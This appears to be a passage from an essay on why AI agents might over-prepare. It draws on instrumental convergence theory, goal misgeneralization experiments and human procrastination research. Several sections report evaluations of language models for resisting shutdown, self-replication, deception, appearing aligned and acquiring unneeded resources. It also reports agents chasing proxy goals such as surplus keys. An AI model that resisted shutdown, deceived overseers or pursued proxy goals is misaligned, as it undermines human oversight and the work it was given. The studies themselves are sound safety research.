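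In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds more truth in the thesis. On his account, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of gambles over outcomes. If one position offers every gamble that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If it extends the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Free information never narrows the range, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. All-purpose resources such as money and computing power extend it in roughly every direction, though Tarsney admits this takes some idealization.

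Gallow objected that some definitions of power make the thesis true but uninteresting. Tarsney replies that his results, though elementary, also show that an agent will accept some risk of a bad outcome in exchange for a position that is more powerful in every direction, provided the risk is small enough. This seems right, but it leaves open how much risk or time the agent will accept. A claim that agents over-prepare depends on such amounts, and Tarsney says very little about them.

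Most real preparation also makes some things easier and others harder. Tarsney proves that, because of this, no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. An agent can either rule out one outcome of its choice and leave the other nine equally likely, or raise one outcome of its choice to 25% and leave the rest at about 8% each. An agent that dreads one outcome and would be happy with any other will rule that one out, while an agent that wants only one outcome will raise its chance. Similarly, a programmer afraid of breaking a live system might spend a spare day making backups, while one who needs a single difficult feature might spend it learning a new library. Without knowing the goal, we can't say which of them is better prepared.

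Tarsney thinks the thesis is more informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost anything is attractive to an agent with almost any goal. That may matter a great deal for a future superintelligence, but it doesn't help us predict what a coding agent will do when given an afternoon to fix one bug.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) questions whether AI agents that seek power would seek enough to disempower humanity. Most people want money, but few rob banks, because they care about other things too. The same reasoning applies to preparation, since agents that tend to prepare may not prepare too much.

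Thorstad also objects to how Turner and colleagues count outcomes. Suppose designers replace the state in which an agent is shut down with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting implies that most reward functions favour going there. If we accept this, designers can easily disguise shutdown as something agents want. We could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, but then we learned little about shutdown by counting states in the first place.

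A version of Dreamland applies to preparation. There may be one way to deliver a report and a thousand ways to arrange the notes for it. If we drew a random reward for each, an arrangement of the notes would have the highest reward 1,000 times in 1,001. Taken literally, this predicts extreme over-preparation, but only because random rewards don't depend on what the client asked for. Gallow accepts as a fair concern that an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have any of the other desires it might have had. The more successful the training, the less we learn about the agent from what random goals would favour.

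### Small jobs

A small, bounded task usually gives an agent no reason to gather general ability. Gallow's example is an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Improving its own reasoning or hoarding resources would be irrational, because it would only delay the delivery.

Bostrom's position is compatible with this. His most dramatic predictions are for a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and could acquire more resources with very little effort. He says that agents without the technology to acquire resources easily may often find it not worth putting any effort or resources into getting more. Most current language-model agents, which work on a single task with a fixed budget, are much closer to that description.

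Preparation can still be worthwhile for a task that looks small, because the task may need a skill the agent lacks. Tools the agent keeps can also save more effort on later tasks than they took to acquire, if the agent is right to expect such tasks.

Most of the preparation that people complain about in AI agents, such as reading a repository or drafting a scoring rubric for one benchmark, would help an agent very little with other goals. Instrumental convergence is a poor explanation for doing too much of it, because the thesis is about means that are useful for nearly any goal. The fact that preparation often helps with the task at hand explains the reading just as well, and it requires no claim about what agents with other goals would do.

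### Tests on language models

Several groups have tested language models for instrumentally convergent behaviour, but they have mostly looked for dangerous behaviour rather than preparation. The best-known test, InstrumentalEval (He et al., 2025), has 76 scenarios in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. A second language model judges whether each answer shows instrumentally convergent reasoning. None of the categories covers reading, planning or building tools for longer than a task needs.

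Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, tested how far a short addition to the prompt could change results on InstrumentalEval, using six versions of Qwen3, an open-weight model. One addition was an instruction to put uninterrupted completion of the objective first and preserve the ability to act. The other was an instruction to be transparent and comply with human overrides, with an explicit ban on behaviour such as deception and resisting shutdown. In the 30-billion-parameter version trained to follow instructions, the share of answers judged instrumentally convergent was 81.7% with the encouraging addition and 2.8% with the forbidding one. Refusals account for part of the difference, since they were more common with the forbidding addition (20% against 13%). The share fell less in versions without instruction training, from 60% to 25% at the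 same size.

Effects this large make it hard to treat a score on this test as a fixed property of the model. But Hoscilowicz reports no results without either addition, so the experiment doesn't show what the models do by default. The encouraging addition is also close to a request for the behaviour the test counts. When he forbade the behaviour, larger models trained to follow instructions or to reason at length scored slightly lower than smaller ones with the same kind of training, but he warns against reading much into differences of a few percentage points.

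A newer study, *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), applies InstrumentalEval to versions of another model, OLMo-3, saved at different points in training. It treats the scores as a measure of what the model writes, not as proof that the model has a corresponding internal goal. The same caution applies to preparation, because a model can write that it would secure more resources first and then not do so when it has a real task and a budget.

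Tests that let agents act are more informative. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) put leading models in charge of a realistic simulated Linux system and looked for five kinds of power-seeking, including acquiring more resources than the task required. After they corrected for errors in the automatic scoring, the estimated rates were between 0 and about 5% per model. Their method detected power-seeking every time they explicitly prompted for it, so the low rates are probably not due to an insensitive test.

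Of the behaviours these tests measure, acquiring unneeded resources is the closest to over-preparation. The low rates are some evidence against a strong general tendency to accumulate resources, at least in system administration. They are little evidence about milder habits, because an agent could spend three hours writing notes about the server without acquiring anything that would count as power.

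*Instrumental Choices* (2026) tests whether command-line agents resist shutdown or acquire resources when little in the prompt encourages either. It collects 168 samples per model and varies eight conditions, including how clear the instructions are, how high the stakes are, whether anyone is monitoring the agent, and whether the legitimate way of finishing the task is blocked. It also counts related shortcuts, which are close to the opposite of over-preparation because agents take them to finish sooner.

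How much the behaviour helps with the task, one of the eight conditions, would be very useful to vary in a test of preparation. An experimenter could give agents a fixed deliverable and an optional tool, then vary how long the tool takes to set up and how much time it saves. Agents that prepare for instrumental reasons should stop setting up the tool when setup would take about as much time as the tool saves. If they still set it up when it saves almost nothing, they are mistaken about its value, indifferent to the time, or attached to the preparation itself.

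## When a means comes to be valued for itself

An agent that values preparation for its own sake can keep preparing after the preparation stops helping, without misjudging anything. Suppose a programmer used to read code only to fix bugs, and over the years has come to enjoy reading it whether or not there is a bug. Reading once had only instrumental value for her, and now it has terminal value as well. She may still care about fixing bugs as much as before.

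An agent that comes to value preparation for itself stops preparing later. In the earlier example of the $1,000 fix, reading costs $50 an hour, so an hour that adds only $20 to the fix isn't worth it. If the agent also values reading in itself, at the equivalent of $40 an hour, that hour is worth $60 and the agent keeps reading. It stops only when an hour would add less than $10 to the fix, which delays the deliverable. An agent that values reading at more than $50 an hour never has a reason to stop, so it may never deliver the fix.

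### Habit and miscalculation

Miscalculation and habit can also make people prepare for too long. Someone who has miscalculated thinks another hour of preparation will help, and stops on learning that it won't. Habit makes a person respond to a familiar cue without considering whether the extra hour will help.

The most useful evidence of whether an agent values a means for itself is what it does once it knows that the means is useless, and how far out of its way it will go. A woman might drive to her office on a Saturday for several reasons. If she thought she had a meeting, a phone call saying there isn't one will send her home. If she set off absent-mindedly, a closed road will probably be enough to remind her what day it is. If she simply likes being at the office, she will carry on after the phone call and find a way round the closed road.

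In *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill used money as an example of a means that comes to be valued for itself. Coins are no more desirable in themselves than a heap of pebbles, and people first want them for what they buy. But money helps to satisfy so many other desires that people come to associate it with all of them. Many then want to possess it more than to use it, and this desire can keep growing while their desires for the things it buys fade. Mill thought that for such people having money had become part of happiness. G. E. Moore objected, in the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica*, that this contradicts Mill's argument that only pleasure is desirable because people desire nothing else. The objection is a serious problem for Mill's ethics, but it matters less for predicting behaviour, because a miser will keep the coins whether he wants the money itself or the pleasure of having it.

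Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, built a theory of personality on changes like this. In one example, a man who first went to sea to earn a living becomes a wealthy banker and still longs for the sea. Allport called this functional autonomy, meaning that a motive grows out of an earlier one and no longer depends on it. His evidence from animals is less convincing. Rats that had learned a long path to a goal kept using it for a time even after learning a shorter one, but habit explains this just as well.

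The psychologist William McDougall had raised a good objection to such theories. If practice could turn a means into a motive, walking and dressing, which everyone practises constantly, ought to be very strong motives. Allport replied that a skill drives people only while it is imperfect. A new driver is eager to drive, but an experienced one drives to get somewhere. Interests last when they can never be completed, as with science or a craft. If Allport is right, preparation is most likely to become attractive in itself when it has no natural end, as with reading around a subject or improving a filing system. He also cites experiments in which people interrupted in a task returned to it despite considerable opposition. That tendency would favour finished work, provided the person had already started on it.

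In *Social Theory and Social Structure*, Merton (1957) described a similar change in bureaucracies, which he called displacement of goals. A bureaucracy needs reliable officials, so it instils devotion to its rules. The officials come to treat the rules as absolute and apply them even where they defeat the organization's purpose. Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. US officials refused Balchen citizenship because his time in Antarctica, with an American expedition, had broken the five years of continuous residence that the law required. But the officials may not have valued the rule for itself. Merton points out that promotion, salaries and pensions also encourage conformity, so an official who cared only about a career might have made the same decision.

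### Working for points and for chocolate

Experiments can remove some of these ambiguities. In *Medium Maximization*, Hsee and colleagues (2003) studied what they call a medium, a token with no value of its own that people receive for their effort and can trade for something they want. In one of the experiments, described in AcaWiki's *Medium maximization*, students could work six minutes for a gallon of vanilla ice cream or seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. About three quarters chose the shorter job and the vanilla.

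A second group could earn 60 points in six minutes or 100 points in seven. They could exchange 50 to 99 points for the vanilla, or 100 for the pistachio. The choice was still between six minutes of work for vanilla and seven for pistachio, but more than half of this group worked the extra minute and took the pistachio. Three other studies in the paper found similar effects.

Hsee and colleagues conclude that a medium misleads people about what they will get, rather than that the students had come to want points for themselves. A hundred points look better than sixty, even to someone who would rather have what sixty will buy. A medium can also make an uncertain reward look certain, or make diminishing returns look steady, which is probably the effect most relevant to preparation. Forty pages of notes are twice as many as twenty, but the report may be hardly any better. People could correct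 all three miscalculations if they noticed them. The students traded in their points at the end, so the experiment couldn't show whether anyone would have worked for points that bought nothing.

Ten years later, Hsee and colleagues used chocolate as the reward in *Overearning* (2013). Participants could earn chocolates in the first phase by listening to bursts of noise, and eat them in the second. They knew from the start that they would have to leave behind any they didn't eat, and that their only aim was to be as happy as possible, according to the blog Chuniversiteit. Some needed 20 noises for each chocolate and others needed 120. Those with the easier rate earned about 11 chocolates on average and ate about four, as the Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness* reports. On these averages, they listened to nearly two thirds of the noise to earn chocolates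 they didn't eat. When the researchers described the procedure to a separate group and asked how many chocolates would satisfy them, the most favourable number was also four.

Outside the laboratory, people who keep earning may be saving for retirement, emergencies or their heirs. Chicago Booth's *Why You're Working Too Hard* reports that Hsee deliberately removed such reasons so that they couldn't explain any overearning he found.

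*Overearning* explains the behaviour as "mindless accumulation", in which people work until they feel tired rather than until they have enough. This is a bad stopping rule, and closer to habit than to a new terminal value. It should cause overearning mainly when earning is easy. Eleven chocolates at the easy rate took about 220 noises, which would have earned fewer than two at the hard rate. Under this rule, an agent that never tired would stop only when its budget ran out.

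Participants may instead have earned spare chocolates in case they turned out to be hungrier than they expected, though seven is a lot to keep in reserve. Or they may have assumed they were supposed to earn chocolates because the experimenters had given them a way to do so. In a blog post, *Overearning another reason not to believe everything you read in the newspapers*, the consultant Aubrey Daniels dismisses the study as narrow, flawed and over-generalized. We can learn little about careers from chocolate, but that doesn't explain why the participants earned so much of it. A bigger worry is that the study seems to have no published direct replications.

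Even if we take both experiments at face value, they show only that people overshot because they counted the wrong thing or had no good rule for when to stop, not that a means had become an end.

### The agent that collected keys

The clearest case in machines is a simple game-playing agent. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to play a maze game called Keys and Chests, using only the image on the screen. The agent picks up a key by walking over it. Reaching a chest with a key opens the chest and uses up the key. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for keys.

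Each key opened one chest, and the training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so the agent could use every key. Langosco and colleagues then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys it already held, which the game draws in a corner of the screen, instead of opening the remaining chests.

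They suggest the agent may have learned this partly because keys gave it a more frequent learning signal than chests. Opening a chest uses up a key, so the agent must first pick up at least one key for each chest it opens. In the training mazes, there was also nearly always a chest left for the key to open. The training algorithm uses a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward is still to come. Once the critic has learned that a chest usually opens soon after the agent gets a key, each new key raises the prediction, and the algorithm strengthens the moves that led to it. The agent can therefore learn to seek keys even though picking them up earns no reward.

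The agent may have come to value keys for themselves, but its behaviour doesn't settle the question. It found keys in mazes it had never seen, so it wasn't repeating a memorised route. It is harder to rule out that the agent miscalculated how useful the extra keys were. Every key was worth fetching in training, and an agent that still treated each one as a way to open another chest would behave in the same way. We can't tell this agent that the extra keys are useless and watch what it does next, as we could with a person. Langosco and colleagues claim only that a plausible proxy goal fits the behaviour.

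The agent's chase after the keys in the corner doesn't fit either interpretation well. It already has those keys, so it would have no reason to pursue them whether it valued owning keys or wanted them for opening chests. It may have learned something cruder, such as an attraction to anything on the screen that looks like a key.

Another of their experiments suggests there may be no single answer to what such an agent values. In CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs through a level to reach a coin, the coin was always at the right-hand end in training, next to a wall. The agent learned to run right, and mostly ignored the coin when it was somewhere else. Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through the wall. The critic, the part of the system that predicts reward, gave its highest prediction just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but the agent ran through the wall and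 kept going right in all 114 cases. The critic and the part that chooses moves had learned different proxies.

### Shields after the monsters are gone

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar failure that depended on the length of the training episodes. The agent moves around a grid and gets +1 for each apple it collects and −1 whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no reward. When a monster runs into an agent with a shield, the monster and the shield are both destroyed. The best strategy is therefore to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples afterwards.

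Some agents trained on episodes of only 25 steps, during which there were almost always monsters left. In tests lasting 200 steps, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so they collected fewer apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps didn't do this, because they had experienced what happens after the last monster is gone. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent moving at random.

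The short-trained agents still ate some apples, so their behaviour fell between pursuing the intended goal and preferring shields at all times. Shah and colleagues treat a goal as a description of what an agent does, so the agent doesn't have to represent the goal internally or desire it.

A shield is a kind of preparation, and these agents had never reached the point of having prepared enough. If short training tasks always end while preparation is still useful, an agent may never learn to recognise when it stops being useful, even though we might expect such tasks to teach it to hurry.

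### How rare the revealing situations can be

In both games, training went wrong because the agent rarely or never met a situation in which pursuing the proxy and pursuing the true goal led to different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows how rare such situations must be for training to fail in this way.

The paper divides a game's levels into two kinds. In a harmless level, every strategy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. In a revealing level (the paper's term is "distinguishing"), some strategy that is best for the proxy goal scores more than C below the best possible score on the true goal, where scores run from 0 to 1. Let α be the share of revealing levels in training and β the larger share in later use.

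Ordinary training aims for the highest average score, but in practice it stops at some strategy that is merely close to the best. Let ε be the shortfall it tolerates. A strategy that pursues only the proxy loses nothing on harmless levels and at most 1 on each revealing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. If

α ≤ ε,

training can settle on that strategy. In later use, the same strategy can lose more than

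βC

on average. Suppose training tolerates a shortfall of 0.02 and 1% of its levels are revealing. The proxy strategy then loses at most 0.01, which is within the tolerance. If 90% of later levels are revealing and C is 0.5, it can lose more than 0.45 there. Whether training really does settle on the proxy depends on what the network finds easiest to learn, which the theorem leaves out.

The alternative they study is minimax-regret training. An agent's regret on a level is the gap between its score and the best possible score on that level. An adversary (a second program) searches for the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. If the agent wastes time on surplus keys, the adversary gives it more levels with surplus keys.

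Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if this training gets within ε of its optimum, the agent's average score in later use will be within ε of the best possible, whatever the mix of levels. The agent can see which level it is in, so some strategy is best on every level and has zero regret. A strategy within ε of that one has a regret of at most ε on each level, and therefore on any mix of levels. The proof assumes that the adversary can find revealing levels to train on and that the reward is correct in those levels.

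They tested this on their own version of Keys and Chests. The harmless levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the revealing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. Ordinary training produced agents that put too much effort into keys unless at least about 10% of the training levels were revealing. The threshold varies a lot between games. About 1% was enough in a maze where the agent had to learn to seek a piece of cheese rather than the dish it usually came with. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues had found that putting the coin in a random place in 2% of levels made the agent much more likely to go for it.

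The most flexible adversary in the study, ACCEL, edits levels as well as selecting them. When a separate algorithm gave it the exact best score for each level, the agents performed well at every share of revealing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. But when ACCEL had to estimate that score from the agent's highest so far, it did worse on Keys and Chests than ordinary training. With only three chests in a level, an agent rarely gets a high score by luck, so the estimate was too low and ACCEL missed the levels where the agent was doing worst.

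That is a serious limitation, because nobody can calculate the best possible result for most real coding or research tasks. A simpler precaution would be to include enough training tasks in which further preparation is useless. If another hour of reading helped in nearly every task an agent trained on, the agent had little chance to learn when to stop.

### A useless key in front of a language model

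Language models can pick up a pattern like this from a few examples, without any reward. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten sample dialogues about evaluating an expression. In each, the computer asked the user for the values of two unknown variables and then gave the answer. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?" before answering, although its instructions were to give the answer once it had all the values. It may simply have been copying the format of the examples, in which a question always came first.

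*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to Keys and Chests. The test used GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model receives a maze as a grid of text symbols, with instructions to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible, and chooses one step at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17%, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key.

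The last figure represents few moves. On average, 97.2% of the model's moves were optimal, so only about 2% of all its moves were wrong ones toward the key. Some of those would have gone toward the key by chance.

In another version, the maze had two equally short routes to the goal, and the key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often than in identical mazes without the key (71.4% compared with 75.5%), but with about 100 pairs of runs, that difference could easily be due to chance.

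So the model usually took the key when doing so added no steps, and usually left it when it required extra steps. An agent that placed a small terminal value on keys would do the same, like the agent that would pay up to $40 for an hour of reading. Arghal and colleagues suggest instead that models learn from text in which keys often go with progress in games, and that the instruction to take the shortest route may not always override that association.

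Arghal and colleagues probably strengthened the association by telling the model in the prompt that keys unlock doors and stressing that it must pick up the key before it can open a door. They also ran the model at low reasoning effort, so it may sometimes have gone for the key by mistake, without checking whether there was a door. If the model valued keys for themselves, it should still make detours for them when told that they open nothing.

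Association, perhaps together with some careless reading of the maze, seems the better explanation. The model didn't pick up the key in 83% of runs without a door. Arghal and colleagues also didn't train it on these mazes, so unlike the agent in Keys and Chests, it had never earned rewards there with keys. But association alone could cause some over-preparation. Plans, checklists and test files often accompany careful work in the text that models learn from, so a model might produce them even when the task has no use for them.

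## Procrastination and task choice in people

Someone can want a report finished, take no pleasure in notes for their own sake, and still spend the week on notes. Economists and psychologists have several explanations, most of which are about avoiding hard or unpleasant work of any kind. These predict over-preparation only where preparing is the easier part of the job. Preparing often is easier, but there is also good evidence that people rush into work with too little preparation.

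### Projects that people start and never finish

*Procrastination on Long-Term Projects* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2002) uses present bias to explain why people abandon projects they still think worthwhile. In its model, a person has to do the two stages of a project on different days. Each stage takes effort on the day she does it. Once both are done, she gets a benefit *v* every day from the next day on. She multiplies all future effort and benefits by β, which is less than 1, and we can ignore any other discounting.

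Suppose she is deciding whether to do a stage with cost *k* today or tomorrow. Waiting makes the cost feel smaller by (1 − β)*k*. It also delays the benefit by a day, a loss she values at β*v*. She does the stage today only if

*k* < β*v*/(1 − β).

With β = 0.8 and a benefit of 1 a day, the limit is 4. A stage that takes 5 units of effort feels like 5 today but only 4 if she leaves it until tomorrow. Waiting saves her 1, and the lost day of benefit counts for only 0.8, so she waits. The next day she faces the same choice and waits again.

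She always plans to do the stage tomorrow but never does it. In the model's terms, she is naive because she doesn't expect to be biased tomorrow. If she correctly predicted her bias, she would finish, because she would know that putting the work off today could mean putting it off for much longer.

For a naive person, how the work is divided matters as much as the total. Suppose three two-stage projects each require 6 units of effort and would return benefits worth that much in six days. If the stages require 3 units each, she finishes. If they require 5 and then 1, she never starts. If they require 1 and then 5, she does the first stage but never the second, which is the worst result because she has put in effort and gained nothing.

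People in the model tend to choose the third kind of project when they can divide the work themselves. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of a 12-hour job for someone who can work at most 8 hours a day. Tomorrow's hours seem less burdensome, so she plans to do 4 today and 8 tomorrow. Suppose β is still 0.8 and having the job done is worth 1.75 hours of effort a day to her, so she puts off any day's work longer than 7 hours. She would finish if the job were split into two 6-hour days, but under her own plan she does the first 4 hours and never does the remaining 8.

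They prove that this freedom makes naive people more likely to start a project and less likely to finish it. The result can fail if people get less done per hour on long days, because that gives them a reason to split the work evenly. In longer projects, a person might do every stage but the last. In their extreme case, someone works a thousand easy days but never does the hard final day.

The first stage was necessary, and she did no more of it than the project needed, so this isn't yet over-preparation. O'Donoghue and Rabin's example of a graduate student looking for a dissertation topic comes closer. Each topic takes 20 units of effort to explore and 95 to write up, and she learns its value only by exploring it. A student without present bias explores between 15 and 16 topics on average and then writes up the best. A naive student with a very slight bias (β = 0.99) also explores between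 15 and 16, but has only a 48% chance of ever writing one up. So the bias adds hardly any exploration and does nearly all of its damage at the writing stage.

The model does produce repeated preparation when early work goes stale. Suppose the first stage is reading that takes 1 unit of effort, and she has to repeat it if she doesn't write immediately afterwards. If she waits, she now loses two days of benefit and has to do the reading again, which raises her limit for the writing stage from 4 units to 12. She therefore finishes the project with stages of 1 and 5 after all. But if the writing takes 12 units or more, she keeps repeating the reading and never writes.

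O'Donoghue and Rabin prove what follows from their assumptions but don't test whether people behave this way. The closest they come to evidence is a suspicion, based on conversations with colleagues, that some new professors do too little research because they spend too much time on teaching, which takes them less effort.

### Escape from an unpleasant task

Another account is that people put off work they dread because turning to something else makes them feel better at once, and this relief makes them more likely to do the same next time. For example, people put off a dreaded ten-minute phone call for weeks, even though it takes almost no effort.

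For *Code Today, Deadline Tomorrow* (2025), Saghi, Zimmermann and Chattopadhyay interviewed 15 software developers about procrastination at work. They quote the psychologist Piers Steel, who defines procrastination as voluntarily delaying something you intended to do while expecting to be worse off for it. This definition excludes people who sensibly change their priorities. The developers said that vague tasks, their own mental and physical state, and poor communication with colleagues could lead them to procrastinate.

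All 15 interviewees described distress such as guilt, frustration or disappointment in themselves, and ten described anxiety and stress. These were mostly feelings they had after putting work off, so if they did it to feel better, the relief didn't last. Some also saw advantages, such as time to find a better solution. Interviews with so few people can't show what caused the delays or whether bad feelings come before or after them.

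Experiments on mental effort are better evidence that people avoid mental effort itself. *The psychology of task management* (Rusou, Amar and Ayal, 2020) describes two of them. Kool and colleagues found that participants preferred the less demanding of two options even when they thought it would make the session longer, so wanting to finish sooner can't explain their choice. Westbrook and colleagues found that participants gave up rewards to avoid a task that took more effort.

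The two accounts overlap, because dread can count as part of the burden of a stage in O'Donoghue and Rabin's model. They differ more in which remedies should work. If people put off a vague task because it feels unpleasant, clarifying it should help even if the amount of work stays the same. Dividing the work into equal stages should help if the cause is present bias, even if every stage is as unpleasant as before. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that a firm might do well to impose almost any schedule rather than let employees set their own.

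Neither account applies equally to everyone. *Precrastination and Time Perspective* cites research finding chronic procrastination in 15–20% of adults. Most people evidently finish most of what they set out to do, perhaps because other people set their deadlines.

### Putting off one useful task with another

In *Productive procrastination*, Westgate, Wormington and colleagues (2017) sorted 1,106 undergraduates into five groups by how they procrastinated on academic work. One group rarely procrastinated. Another put off academic work by doing other academic work, such as organizing notes instead of studying for an exam. A third did useful things outside their studies, and the remaining two were less productive.

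The groups differed in grades, alcohol-related problems and cravings, and risk of alcohol use disorders. Overall, the students who didn't procrastinate and those who switched to other academic work did best. Those who switched to useful work outside their studies were among the groups that did worst. The substitute task may therefore have to serve the same goal as the postponed one, not just be useful in some way, although a survey can't rule out that better students choose better distractions.

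*Not all procrastination is created equal* combines 21 studies with 4,864 participants. It counts procrastination as productive only when the substitute task also serves one of the person's goals. Unproductive procrastination harmed well-being and performance, but productive procrastination harmed neither. The pattern was the same in the 11 studies that measured people once, the five that followed them over time and the five experiments, so differences between the people who choose each kind probably don't fully explain it.

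Much of the work people do while putting off an important task is probably not wasted. Someone has to answer routine email at some point, for example, and if the important task also gets done in time, only the order has changed. An observer who sees only the hour spent on email will tend to overestimate the loss.

The order of tasks can still matter. A student who organizes notes on Monday can still revise on Thursday, and the exam date pushes them to do it. An agent whose budget runs out during preparation, like the video agents in *AgenticVBench*, can't do the remaining work later. Even if the average effect on people's performance is near zero, some may also lose a lot while others gain.

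### Small tasks first

Rusou and colleagues built a game to find out whether people choose easy tasks even when those tasks earn them less. Participants played employees of a real estate company and had 15 minutes to look up information about apartments on a price list. A small task needed 3 pieces of information and earned 1 point. A large task needed 9 and earned 4 points, so large tasks earned a third more points per piece of information. Nobody had time for all 30 tasks. Participants used their points to enter lotteries for shopping coupons.

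In the first study, the researchers told some of the 111 students to begin with small tasks and others with large ones, then let them choose freely. Those who began with small tasks earned 8.8 points on average, and those who began with large ones earned 15.2. Of the 41 students who could choose from the start, 54% began with a small task, which is no different from chance.

The second study gave a clearer result. Of 136 students who were free to choose their tasks, 65% began with a small one. Small tasks made up 84% of what these students did, compared with 21% for those who began with a large task. Students who began with a small task earned 7.7 points on average, while the others earned 11.3.

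The higher rate of pay explains less than half of that difference. The students who began with small tasks also looked up fewer pieces of information (20.8 against 26.1), perhaps because opening each new apartment took time. Slower students may also have preferred small tasks, but that can't explain the similar gap in the first study, where the researchers randomly assigned which tasks people began with.

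Rusou and colleagues suggest several reasons for the preference. People may dislike effort, or want each task to be over quickly. They may compare one small task with one large task and forget that the session lasts 15 minutes either way. Or they may count finished tasks because that is easier than working out which tasks pay best. Rusou and colleagues cite a similar finding that people with several debts tend to pay off the smallest first, regardless of interest rates.

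Students who described themselves as logical thinkers did fewer small tasks, though the correlation was modest (−0.24). If this carries over to AI agents at all, it suggests that more capable agents would be less likely to favour preparation over finished work, which is the opposite of the main hypothesis.

However, none of the small tasks was preparation. Each earned its own point, so the game shows that people favour small pieces of finished work over large ones. We can apply this result to preparation only if we assume that preparatory steps are usually smaller and easier to complete than the deliverable, which is true of a checklist but not of a new test framework.

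Deadlines can also pull people away from what matters most. *Workplace precrastination* describes the mere urgency effect as a compulsion to act quickly under perceived time pressure, even when there are better options. This would lead someone to answer an unimportant message that seems to need a reply today before working on a valuable report. But the effect doesn't clearly favour preparation, because notes and filing systems seldom have deadlines and deliverables usually do.

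### When people start too soon

In 2014 David Rosenbaum and colleagues reported a tendency they called pre-crastination. They asked college students to walk along a path, pick up one of two buckets and carry it to the end, choosing whichever seemed easier. Most often the students took the bucket nearer the start, although the researchers had expected them to take the one nearer the end, which they would not have to carry as far. In their Scientific American article *Pre-Crastination*, the researchers report that most explained this choice by saying something like "I wanted to get the task done as soon as possible".

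Choosing the nearer bucket didn't get the task done any sooner, because the students had to walk the same distance either way. Nine experiments with more than 250 students found no hidden advantage in that choice. Pigeons that had to peck a screen three times for food similarly moved to the final position on the second peck, even though they gained nothing by it.

The researchers suggest that completing something, however trivial, is rewarding in itself. Another possible explanation is that doing a task at once saves having to remember it, though they doubt this fully explains the behaviour, since picking up a bucket takes little memory. Richter (2015), in *Pre-crastination*, questions whether the phenomenon is new.

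Pre-crastination is the tendency to hurry when it would be better to wait, as when someone answers a difficult email before thinking it through. It can be consistent with over-preparation, because the students who showed it were hurrying to complete an intermediate step and finished the whole task no earlier. The same impulse could lead someone to set up folders and write a task list before starting a report, since those are the first things they can complete. The researchers who discovered pre-crastination similarly warn that procrastinators also have to resist small, trivial tasks that are rewarding to finish.

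The paradox of the active user, which John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson named in the 1980s, is better evidence that people sometimes prepare too little. Computer users often start work in a new program without learning how it works, even when learning would soon save them more time than it took. If an hour with the manual saved someone three minutes a day, they would recover the hour in 20 working days, yet many people use a program for years without reading the manual. Present bias explains this as easily as it explains unfinished reports, because here the preparation is unpleasant and people want to get on with the work.

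People also make up their minds on less information than they expect to need. *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (Klein and O'Brien, 2018) reports seven studies that found this. In one, some participants predicted how many paintings in a single style they would need to see to know whether they liked it, and others viewed the paintings one by one and said when they knew. The first group predicted about 16 on average, while the second needed between three and four. The second group had to view all 40 paintings regardless, so they could not save time by deciding early.

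They didn't necessarily stop too soon, since the paintings were very similar and nobody can be wrong about what they like. The predictions are more worrying, because people who overestimate how much information they will use may pay for too much of it.

Klein and O'Brien asked people to guess the winners of 20 US Senate elections from photographs of the candidates. Each correct guess earned ten cents. Participants could look at each pair for one second for free, or give up 20% to 50% of their winnings to look for two to five seconds. About 60% paid for more time. The extra time made no difference to accuracy, which was around 15 out of 20 at every viewing length, and paying for it lowered average earnings from nearly $1.50 to $1.26.

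In another study, business students wrote short essays for a hypothetical job application and tried to match the number a hiring manager would read before forming an impression. The researchers told them that writing too many or too few would lose them the job, so the students had no reason to add extra essays for safety. The students wrote 3.8 essays on average, and the managers read 2.1.

These results suggest that people prepare too much when they must decide the amount in advance, and rather little when they can stop as soon as they feel ready. A person who plans a week of reading may well be planning too much, but may then stop after a day or two. Whether the job gets too much or too little preparation depends on whether the person follows the plan or stops when they feel ready.

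### Programmers with AI tools

Programmers are a useful case because AI tools have made part of their work take much less effort, and software companies record nearly everything they produce. A programmer saves a set of changes as a commit, proposes changes for colleagues to review in a pull request, and publishes a version for users as a release.

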